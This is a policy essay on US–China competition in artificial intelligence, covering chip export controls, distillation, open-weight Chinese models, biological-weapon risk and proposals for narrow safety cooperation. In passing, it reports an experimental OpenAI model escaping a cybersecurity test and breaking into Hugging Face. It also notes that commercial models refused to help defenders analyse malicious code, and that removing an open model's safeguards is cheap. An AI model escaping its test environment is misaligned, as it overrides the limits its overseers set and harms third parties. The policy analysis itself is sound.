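# US–China competition in AI and the national security case for international AI agreements

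## Background to the rivalry and the danger

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments see AI as a foundation of economic and military power. American officials restrict the chips that China can buy, while Chinese officials want an industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The two governments have also begun to talk about dangers that neither country can protect itself from alone. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026) recalls a first session on AI risks in Geneva in 2024, when he was President Biden's national security adviser. The subject came up again around the Trump–Xi summits of 2026.

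The basic argument for international agreements on AI is that Congress can regulate laboratories in the United States but not in China, while a sufficiently dangerous model from either country could harm people in both.

### Two AI industries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the US contest to build one as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep their best models closed, which means customers can send requests to a model on the company's computers and receive answers, but can't get a copy of the model itself.

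China has dozens of AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up. Gul calls all three minor players in a field that also includes the e-commerce giant Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan. Most of the leading Chinese developers give their models away.

Chinese developers give away their models' weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how a model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published on July 27, 2026, was the largest open-weight model at its release, with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, it ranked third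 in an independent evaluator's tests, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The split between the countries is not perfect, since Meta and some American start-ups publish weights too.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to release K3's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Open weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. President Xi Jinping also encouraged open release, telling a Shanghai conference that July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) notes that he warned in the same speech about how fast AI was advancing.

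Chinese open-weight models have spread widely. Data from Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, put Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads, Xinhua reports. According to Mozilla figures cited in Peter Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Neither figure measures Chinese models' share of all AI use, because closed models can't be downloaded and the OpenRouter ranking leaves out the many customers who buy directly from American companies.

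Openness affects security because it makes safeguards easier to remove. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards after release, watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer. Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody monitors how they use it. Open models can also help defenders. Hall gives the example of an experimental OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. The site first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

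The American advantage is clearest in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Washington has tried to preserve it with export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the sweeping controls on technology for China to October 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 statement that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Its popularity is evidence that Chinese chips can produce a useful model, but weaker evidence that they can produce a frontier one, since popularity also depends on price.

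Distillation lets developers get by with fewer chips. They train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies some of its abilities at much less cost than learning them from scratch. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic told the US Senate in June 2026 that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it. This is an accusation by a competitor. Amodei thinks distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

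### Why biological weapons are the standard example

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. The worry about AI is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful uplift to novices. This does not mean the tests found such uplift, and the studies that try to measure it directly need separate discussion.

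Writers on US–China agreements return to the example of a pathogen made with an AI model's help because it has an unusual combination of features. A contagious pathogen crosses borders without anyone carrying it there on purpose. Its maker might be a small group, or conceivably one person, with no territory to retaliate against. And the victims may live in countries that had no say over how the developer trained, tested or released the model. Chemical agents and toxins do not spread from person to person, so the argument is about pathogens that can start an epidemic.

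Defence is also slow. Amodei worries that a capable model might help an attacker quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a concern for testing to settle. However, an attacker still needs a laboratory, equipment, trained people and experiments that work. The Belfer Center at Harvard judges that these physical bottlenecks still matter, although they are weakening.

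States seem less likely than terrorists to use biological weapons. Nathan Paxton writes in *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that these weapons are slower and less predictable than others, so their usefulness to a government is doubtful. A government that released a contagious agent would also expose its own population. States may still run biological weapons programmes, but these drawbacks help explain why the discussion between Washington and Beijing has centred on terrorists and other non-state actors.

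### Four dangers that are often run together

"The risk from Chinese AI" can mean at least four things, and a policy that helps with one may do nothing for another.

Non-state actors could misuse AI in the way just described, or for cyberattacks and sabotage. *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. In it, Kyle Chan points out that both countries are potential targets. He also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user turns to one country's models after the other's refuse a dangerous request. Qi Haotian, replying to him, agrees that preventing such harm is no concession to a rival, but adds that restrictions should not hold back legitimate development. Two non-governmental arms control bodies, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), have taken a similar position. Their *Joint Statement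 on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which binds neither government, describes non-state misuse of biology as something "no country can manage alone".

Hostile use of AI by the Chinese state is a separate risk. Amodei is most concerned that an authoritarian government will gain permanent military superiority or perfect repression at home, and he ranks misuse second. He notes that open weights are irrelevant to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one a Chinese laboratory trains in secret for the army and the security services. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) also separates direct use of AI by the Communist Party from the spread of Chinese models around the world. He thinks the most significant risks come from the political system behind the models, and cites a 2017 law that requires every Chinese organisation to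 assist state intelligence work.

Beijing, for its part, may well fear American superiority in AI. Paxton suggests that Chinese leaders who hear Americans call for such superiority, and find themselves locked out of the technology, could see a threat whatever reassurances Washington offers. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look offensive to the other, which responds in kind.

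Humans could lose control of AI even without a malicious user or a hostile government. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, treats this as a danger to Americans and Chinese alike, as do some people close to the Chinese industry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a largely Chinese report with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, raises the possibility that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent system. It urges caution about work towards such systems until developers can show that they are safe and controllable. The report states that its contributors do not speak for any country, so it is better evidence of Chinese experts' views than of the leadership's.

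The final danger is accidental military escalation. Sullivan argues that as armed forces use AI to respond faster to what they detect, a system becomes more likely to set off a conflict nobody chose. Biden and Xi addressed part of this risk in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That one-sentence commitment took more than a year to negotiate. The World Internet Conference report does not discuss military AI.

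Both governments have reason to fear non-state misuse, loss of control and accidental escalation. The United States also fears hostile use of AI by the Chinese state, but it cannot expect China to help with that. Even the shared dangers may not get priority, because a government that fears an AI accident may fear falling behind more.

### The security argument, step by step

The national security case for agreements does not require goodwill towards China. In its simplest form it runs:

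1. An AI model able to help someone start a pandemic endangers Americans wherever its developer is.
2. American law does not bind Chinese laboratories.
3. Denying China chips and know-how delays such a model there but does not prevent it.
4. Therefore American safety depends partly on Chinese conduct.

The claim that a dangerous model anywhere endangers everyone depends on two factual questions. The first is whether AI meaningfully helps people make biological weapons, which uplift studies try to measure. The second is whether Chinese models are capable enough, and have weak enough safeguards, to give that help to someone who wants it. If the help is small, or if practical obstacles stop nearly everyone anyway, the rest of the argument is much weaker, at least for biology.

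The claim about American law is the least disputed, though it needs a qualification. Washington can set conditions on Chinese models that companies offer or use in the United States, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes holding them to the same testing as domestic ones. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models of any origin. Including them would help with businesses that follow the law, but it would not affect a terrorist running downloaded weights in a third country. Amodei objects to banning American companies from using Chinese models on much the same grounds, arguing that the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

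The serious disagreement starts with the premise that denial only delays. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, says that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of what American ones do, but that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage. That seems right for military competition, where relative strength counts. The risk of biological misuse, however, depends on whether a model passes some fixed level of ability, and a Chinese model that does so a few months after an American one still creates that risk. Remler argues more generally for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail. Delay still has value if governments use the time to build defences, so the size of the capability lag (the time one country's models take to reach a level the other's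 have already reached) matters to this premise as well as the first.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that the United States should seek an agreement. It could instead respond to its dependence on Chinese conduct by applying pressure or by investing in vaccines and detection. The case for an agreement also requires that it would improve Chinese conduct enough to justify what the United States would give up. Four of the later questions bear on this further premise: whether Beijing sees the same dangers, what earlier agreements between rivals achieved, when restraint serves both countries, and whether either could check that the other was complying.

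American views fall into three broad positions. Supporters of keeping ahead, including Anthropic, hold that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute. Supporters of cooperation on specific dangers, such as Hass and Chan in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, would let the two countries compete vigorously while agreeing on common safety guidelines, sharing some information about misuse and opening an emergency line. Supporters of binding limits, such as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed safely. These positions can overlap. Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China but also thinks Beijing might join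 a limited effort against AI-assisted biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

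## The case for keeping ahead and denying China the means

Supporters of international AI agreements and people who want the United States to stay ahead agree that American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, but they draw different conclusions from this. The second group argues that because Washington can't control what Chinese developers build, it should keep American models ahead and make the next Chinese model harder to produce.

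### What a lead is supposed to buy

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case on CNBC on November 20, 2026, after returning from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

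The reasoning is easiest to follow in cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws helps both those who want to exploit them and those who want to fix them. If an American laboratory builds such a model several months before any Chinese one, it can delay general release and give the companies that maintain important software access first. They can then fix the flaws they find before an open-weight model with similar abilities appears.

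*Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, describes an interval of this kind. That September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report concludes that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. The gap in its own example is five months, so the doubt is more about whether such a lead is safe than about its length. Defenders can still do a good deal in five months if they have access to the American model and use it.

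President Trump has argued more broadly that winning the competition would itself help with the risks. On September 12, 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to "some guardrails, some safety measures", but he too worried that the United States could lose its edge over China.

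Trump also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying, before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He has since become less reluctant. Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) on November 9, and less than two weeks later Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

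Bessent's argument is the better of the two because he explains how a lead would help, which is that a better American model can help defenders against a Chinese one. But Amodei was worried that development was moving faster than safety measures across the industry, including at American laboratories, and staying ahead of China doesn't make American models safer.

### Why supporters of this view distrust talks

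Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, set out the case against negotiating with China in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024). Their main example is a 2006 technology agreement that put an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the core of China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They add that Beijing claims to respect UN sanctions on North Korea while helping Pyongyang evade them.

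They expect AI safety talks to go the same way. Beijing would offer cooperation in exchange for easier access to American technology and data. It would help write agreements that make American AI less competitive, sign them, break them, and then demand more concessions in return for future compliance. The United States would have given up technology and kept to limits that its rival ignored.

Another reason for distrust, according to Remler, is that the two governments may mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values", and developers must pass a broadly defined security assessment before they offer a product to the public. A 2025 Chinese framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks. Remler concludes that China uses AI governance for political control, and that Beijing leaves terms such as "AI safety"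 undefined abroad, which hides this. An American negotiator could therefore win a promise of "safe" AI that commits Beijing to little more than censorship.

These are good reasons to be careful about what an agreement contains, but they count less against some agreements than others. The Westinghouse deal was meant to transfer technology, whereas a promise to test whether models can help make biological weapons needn't transfer any. Precise wording would also deal with much of Remler's objection, since "pathogen" means the same thing in both languages. The fear that China would cheat is harder to answer, and it applies most strongly to limits on AI development, where the side that complied would fall behind.

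Some evidence also suggests that Beijing can gain leverage over American technology policy without safety talks. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed chip restrictions on Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes those relations as a fragile truce on trade. If Trump was right about Lutnick's motive, trade diplomacy produced the concession that de la Bruyère and Picarsic feared.

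### Dangerous however far behind

*Red Lines*, Remler's June 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines what models from seven Chinese developers can already do. Much American debate about Chinese AI focuses instead on how far China is behind the United States. Remler argues that policy based on such rankings makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

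Remler sorts the harms into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military power, cyberattacks and concerns about biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, espionage and influence campaigns, and the "economic-technological" domain covers industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese systems. When these systems are adopted abroad, their weaknesses spread too. As an example, Remler cites a government test in which agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

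His six recommendations are mostly about gathering information. For example, he wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run a classified programme that attacks Chinese models to find their flaws. These measures are modest compared with the threat he describes, but they fit his complaint that Washington and its allies know too little about these systems.

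The House investigation, which began in April 2026, looked at how far Chinese models had spread into American business. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), it examined where the models came from, how they were trained and whether American open-weight models offered a real alternative. Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

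The report's first of five findings is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives three examples. Airbnb runs an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its flagship model on a Moonshot model, a fact that became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models.

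The second finding explains why. Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. In the ranking the committees consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The third finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, and that American firms are helping by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

The fourth finding is that Beijing deliberately promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that developers have begun to profit from that dependence. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a start-up that has given away an expensive model has an ordinary commercial reason to charge large resellers, so the licences are weak evidence of a state plan. The chairmen's better evidence is a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem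 with "international influence". They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would hurt American companies that depend on those models but would make misuse by terrorists less likely.

The last finding is that the risks are growing as the models improve. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the committees, someone could reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. None of the five findings is specifically about biological weapons, but the last one matters for them because it suggests that safeguards on an open model may offer little protection against anyone with a few thousand dollars.

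The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They warn that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, however, told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

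### How the tools of denial work

The oldest tool is the chip licence. An American company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on some of these applications. It limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number that American customers have received. The seller must show that the exports won't take supply from Americans, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The best chip available to China on these terms is Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it, as China tries to build its own chips.

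American licence requirements depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chip is going, because a Chinese company could otherwise easily avoid them by sending chips to a subsidiary in another country. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

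Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad to train their models, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia and sending it their work over the internet. Megaspeed sold Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Tang reports investigations in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia.

The Commerce Department addressed renting in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it works as follows:

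1. A company that exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them.
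3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among linked sites.
4. A data centre that already provides this much compute to such customers has 90 days to get a licence, which means until mid-February 2027.

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold should catch any serious attempt to train one without affecting small customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. The requirement applies only to what sellers know, so its effect depends largely on whether they find out who a data centre's customers are.

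The politics behind the rule were unusual. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Some in Congress want to go further. The House has passed a bill to put remote access under export controls, and Tang describes Senate proposals to track chips and make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions.

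Distillation is harder to control, because the developer copying a model needs only its answers. The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, shortly before the House investigation began, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said six leading Chinese developers had used distillation, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The House chairmen say distillation uses fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. American laboratories can try to detect and block such accounts, and the government can punish the companies behind them afterwards.

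Bessent has threatened sanctions for this. Washington could also add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Zhipu was already on that list when it released the model that alarmed the House chairmen, so listing a company doesn't necessarily stop it.

Restrictions on using Chinese models come last, after a developer has built and released one. The most developed plan is in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department. He thinks an immediate ban would fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He would start with public testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests American and Chinese models.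 The results would support voluntary standards that cloud companies and federal buyers could adopt.

Binding restrictions would follow under the Commerce Department's existing power over foreign information technology. The department used that power to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky's products in 2024 and to restrict Chinese connected cars in 2025, so it could target one company's AI models or a whole category of them. The House chairmen would move faster on some measures. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, contractors' government work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and keeping a record of which models a product contains. They also want an American open-weight initiative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation with a similar aim.

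The standards plan would test models for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as well as for security flaws, which would limit its effect on Chinese conduct. Chinese developers must build the party's values into products for their home market, so their models might fail even if they were well guarded against misuse. The developers could pass a separate standard that covered only dangerous help with weapons.

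### What denial doesn't reach

The Just Security proposal doesn't rest on bans, so it can probably accommodate the objection that they can't stop a terrorist abroad from downloading a model. Its restrictions on use are meant to protect American companies from insecure code, propaganda and dependence. For everything else, it proposes to "go on offense" by cutting off the chips and the distillation that Chinese developers rely on. This is a fair reply for future models, but it leaves the released ones in circulation. It also works only if denial keeps Chinese developers from building dangerous models, or at least delays them long enough to matter.

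How long a lead needs to be depends on the danger. Five months might be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find. It is too short for vaccines, since Amodei expects biological defences to take years. Some biological measures, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, could be quicker, but having a lead doesn't ensure that anyone adopts them.

Supporters' own accounts suggest that Washington has wasted some of the time it had. According to the Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results stayed in the Commerce Department for months. In July 2025 the administration's action plan called for a centre to share information on AI threats, and Remler was still asking for one in June 2026. Supporters can answer that these delays are a reason to use the lead better, and they have proposed ways to do so. An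 American and British assessment of Kimi K3 took only days to publish, and the Just Security article suggests that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. The House chairmen also want agencies to share threat information and strengthen defences. Most of these proposals would help more against cyberattacks than against a pandemic.

The argument for a lead is also hard to combine with the claim that Chinese models are dangerous in absolute terms. The United States can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing China down, but only slowing China down delays the day when a Chinese model can do a particular harm. Speeding up might even bring that day closer. If the House chairmen are right that much of China's progress comes from copying American models, each better American model gives Chinese developers something better to copy. Supporters of denial would reasonably reply that this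 is why distillation needs penalties, but the case for racing ahead then depends on stopping a practice that six leading Chinese developers have apparently carried out on an industrial scale.

Supporters of an American lead need not reject every agreement. Bessent called for American superiority in the same interview in which he defended the understanding on military AI, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Amodei makes a similar exception for biological weapons. The stronger versions of the position therefore leave room for agreements that neither transfer technology nor slow American laboratories. Their supporters have to judge such agreements by what they would add to the policy of denying China the means to catch up.

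## The case for cooperating on specific dangers

Supporters of limited cooperation argue that two governments can compete to build the best AI and still warn each other about a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Most do not object to export controls, and at least one wants Washington to make them much stricter. But they think the United States will eventually need Chinese help with some dangers, however far ahead it gets, so they would talk to Beijing about those dangers only. They disagree about how much to share and what to expect in return.

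### Four proposals

The most modest proposal comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and explain how they deal with a short list of dangers. These are models that help with cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use, and unreliable models whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models before release and what they do to make them safer.

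Neither side would promise anything in exchange. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it thinks doing so is wise, whether or not the other does the same. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They also wouldn't press China to stop releasing open-weight models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington doesn't restrict American developers in this way. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested using the dialogue to define red lines, including some on biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much to hope for until the two sides trust each other more.

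Parallel action can correct a lack of knowledge but little else. A Chinese developer that doesn't know how to test for biological misuse might start testing if Americans explained how. But a developer that already knows how, and has decided that testing would delay a release too long, would have no new reason to change its mind.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under Biden, expects even less from talks at present. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, he agreed that both countries want to stop a non-state actor from making a biological weapon with AI. But he argued that Beijing worries more about falling behind. In his view, Beijing thinks it can close a gap he put at eight months, so it won't accept limits that would hinder that effort, and it treats safety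 talks as a chance to ask for technology.

He proposes combining a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure". Washington would close the loopholes in its export controls and extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on their own AI in exchange for even modest limits on America's. He thinks they would also be more likely to comply, because they would expect better American models to detect cheating.

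A longer lead could, however, make Beijing put even more into catching up, if fear of falling behind is what drives it. Washington would also have to accept constraints on its own models when its advantage was greatest and it had the least reason to. McGuire says that an agreement reached under present conditions would be impossible to verify, but he does not explain how a better model would let American officials see into a Chinese data centre. Still, his agenda for the dialogue is close to the Brookings one, since both would restrict it to safety and leave out chips.

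RAND is more concerned about what Chinese researchers would learn. Many techniques for making AI safer have other uses. For example, training a model to give answers that people rate highly works as well for Communist Party ideology as for values that Americans would support. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can help train another model to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help a developer short of chips. Improvements in safety might also encourage China to put AI into weapons sooner.

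A January 2025 RAND commentary therefore suggests starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management, red lines, how to run a government testing institute and how to report incidents. Americans might also learn from China about incident reporting. At the time, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while the United States was still discussing the idea.

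The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has focused on loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing that April to discuss loss of control with researchers, officials and people from industry. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method from intelligence work: analysts decide what signs would precede a crisis, then watch for them. The three concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they had gone to argue for one and don't report any specific commitment from a Chinese official.

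The method could also work for biology. Experts from both countries could agree on which test results would be alarming, before either country had a particular company's model to defend.

### What they could exchange about biology

The Brookings and RAND proposals have different implications for biological misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander want testing to be a main subject of the talks, but RAND's argument about cyber tests also applies to tests of biological knowledge. A developer could train a model on the questions, and an attacker could learn from them what to ask.

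A government could describe who took part in a study, what help they had, what result would have worried it and what result it got, without sharing the study's questions. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan similarly proposes starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Open weights make it easier to compare results. CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it without permission, and a Chinese institute can test the same model to check the result. Chinese testers can't get the weights of a closed American model. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, its powerful cybersecurity model, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Triolo that such access is now "politically radioactive" in Washington. So American officials would offer descriptions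 of tests on American models while asking Chinese officials to discuss models that anyone can examine.

Warnings would be simpler to share. One government could tell the other that a released model gave dangerous help, that someone had found a way around a model's safeguards, or that a suspicious user had been trying several countries' models in turn. Warnings about users would help counter the safety arbitrage that Chan describes, but they would involve passing a customer's details to a foreign government, and companies and intelligence agencies would have good reasons to object.

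Release standards would probably matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights once they are out. In a 2026 Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A common standard could still allow open release but require developers to first test how much dangerous biological help a model gives, both with its safeguards in place and after someone has tried to remove them, and to withhold the model if it gives too much. Such a standard would go further than the Brookings proposal, which leaves release restrictions for later. MacCarthy and Schonander do suggest joint work on making safeguards in open models harder to remove, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

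The two countries could also cooperate on DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer who placed it. This would involve no AI secrets, and it would help against attackers whichever AI model they used, or if they used none. Screening in one country is less effective if a refused customer can order from the other, so each has a selfish interest in the other's rules. By RAND's criteria, screening is an especially good subject for talks, although it covers only one part of the process of making a biological weapon.

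### From Geneva to Washington

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in May 2024, and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade. McGuire gives a harsher account, saying the Americans outlined shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Both accounts are American, and one is from a former official in the government that sent the American team.

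MacCarthy and Schonander see the November 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model for later understandings, because each country already thought the restraint was sensible and neither made it conditional on the other. McGuire also thinks the statement was a good step, but doubts that similar ones will follow. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military area in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

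Talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos announcement had alarmed people in both countries about cyberattacks. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, the specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

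According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now handling the AI dialogue, whereas diplomats and scientists had shaped the Geneva round. The trade teams met often and had a stable working relationship. But their involvement would probably push the talks towards export controls, according to the analysis, and MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire all want to exclude that subject.

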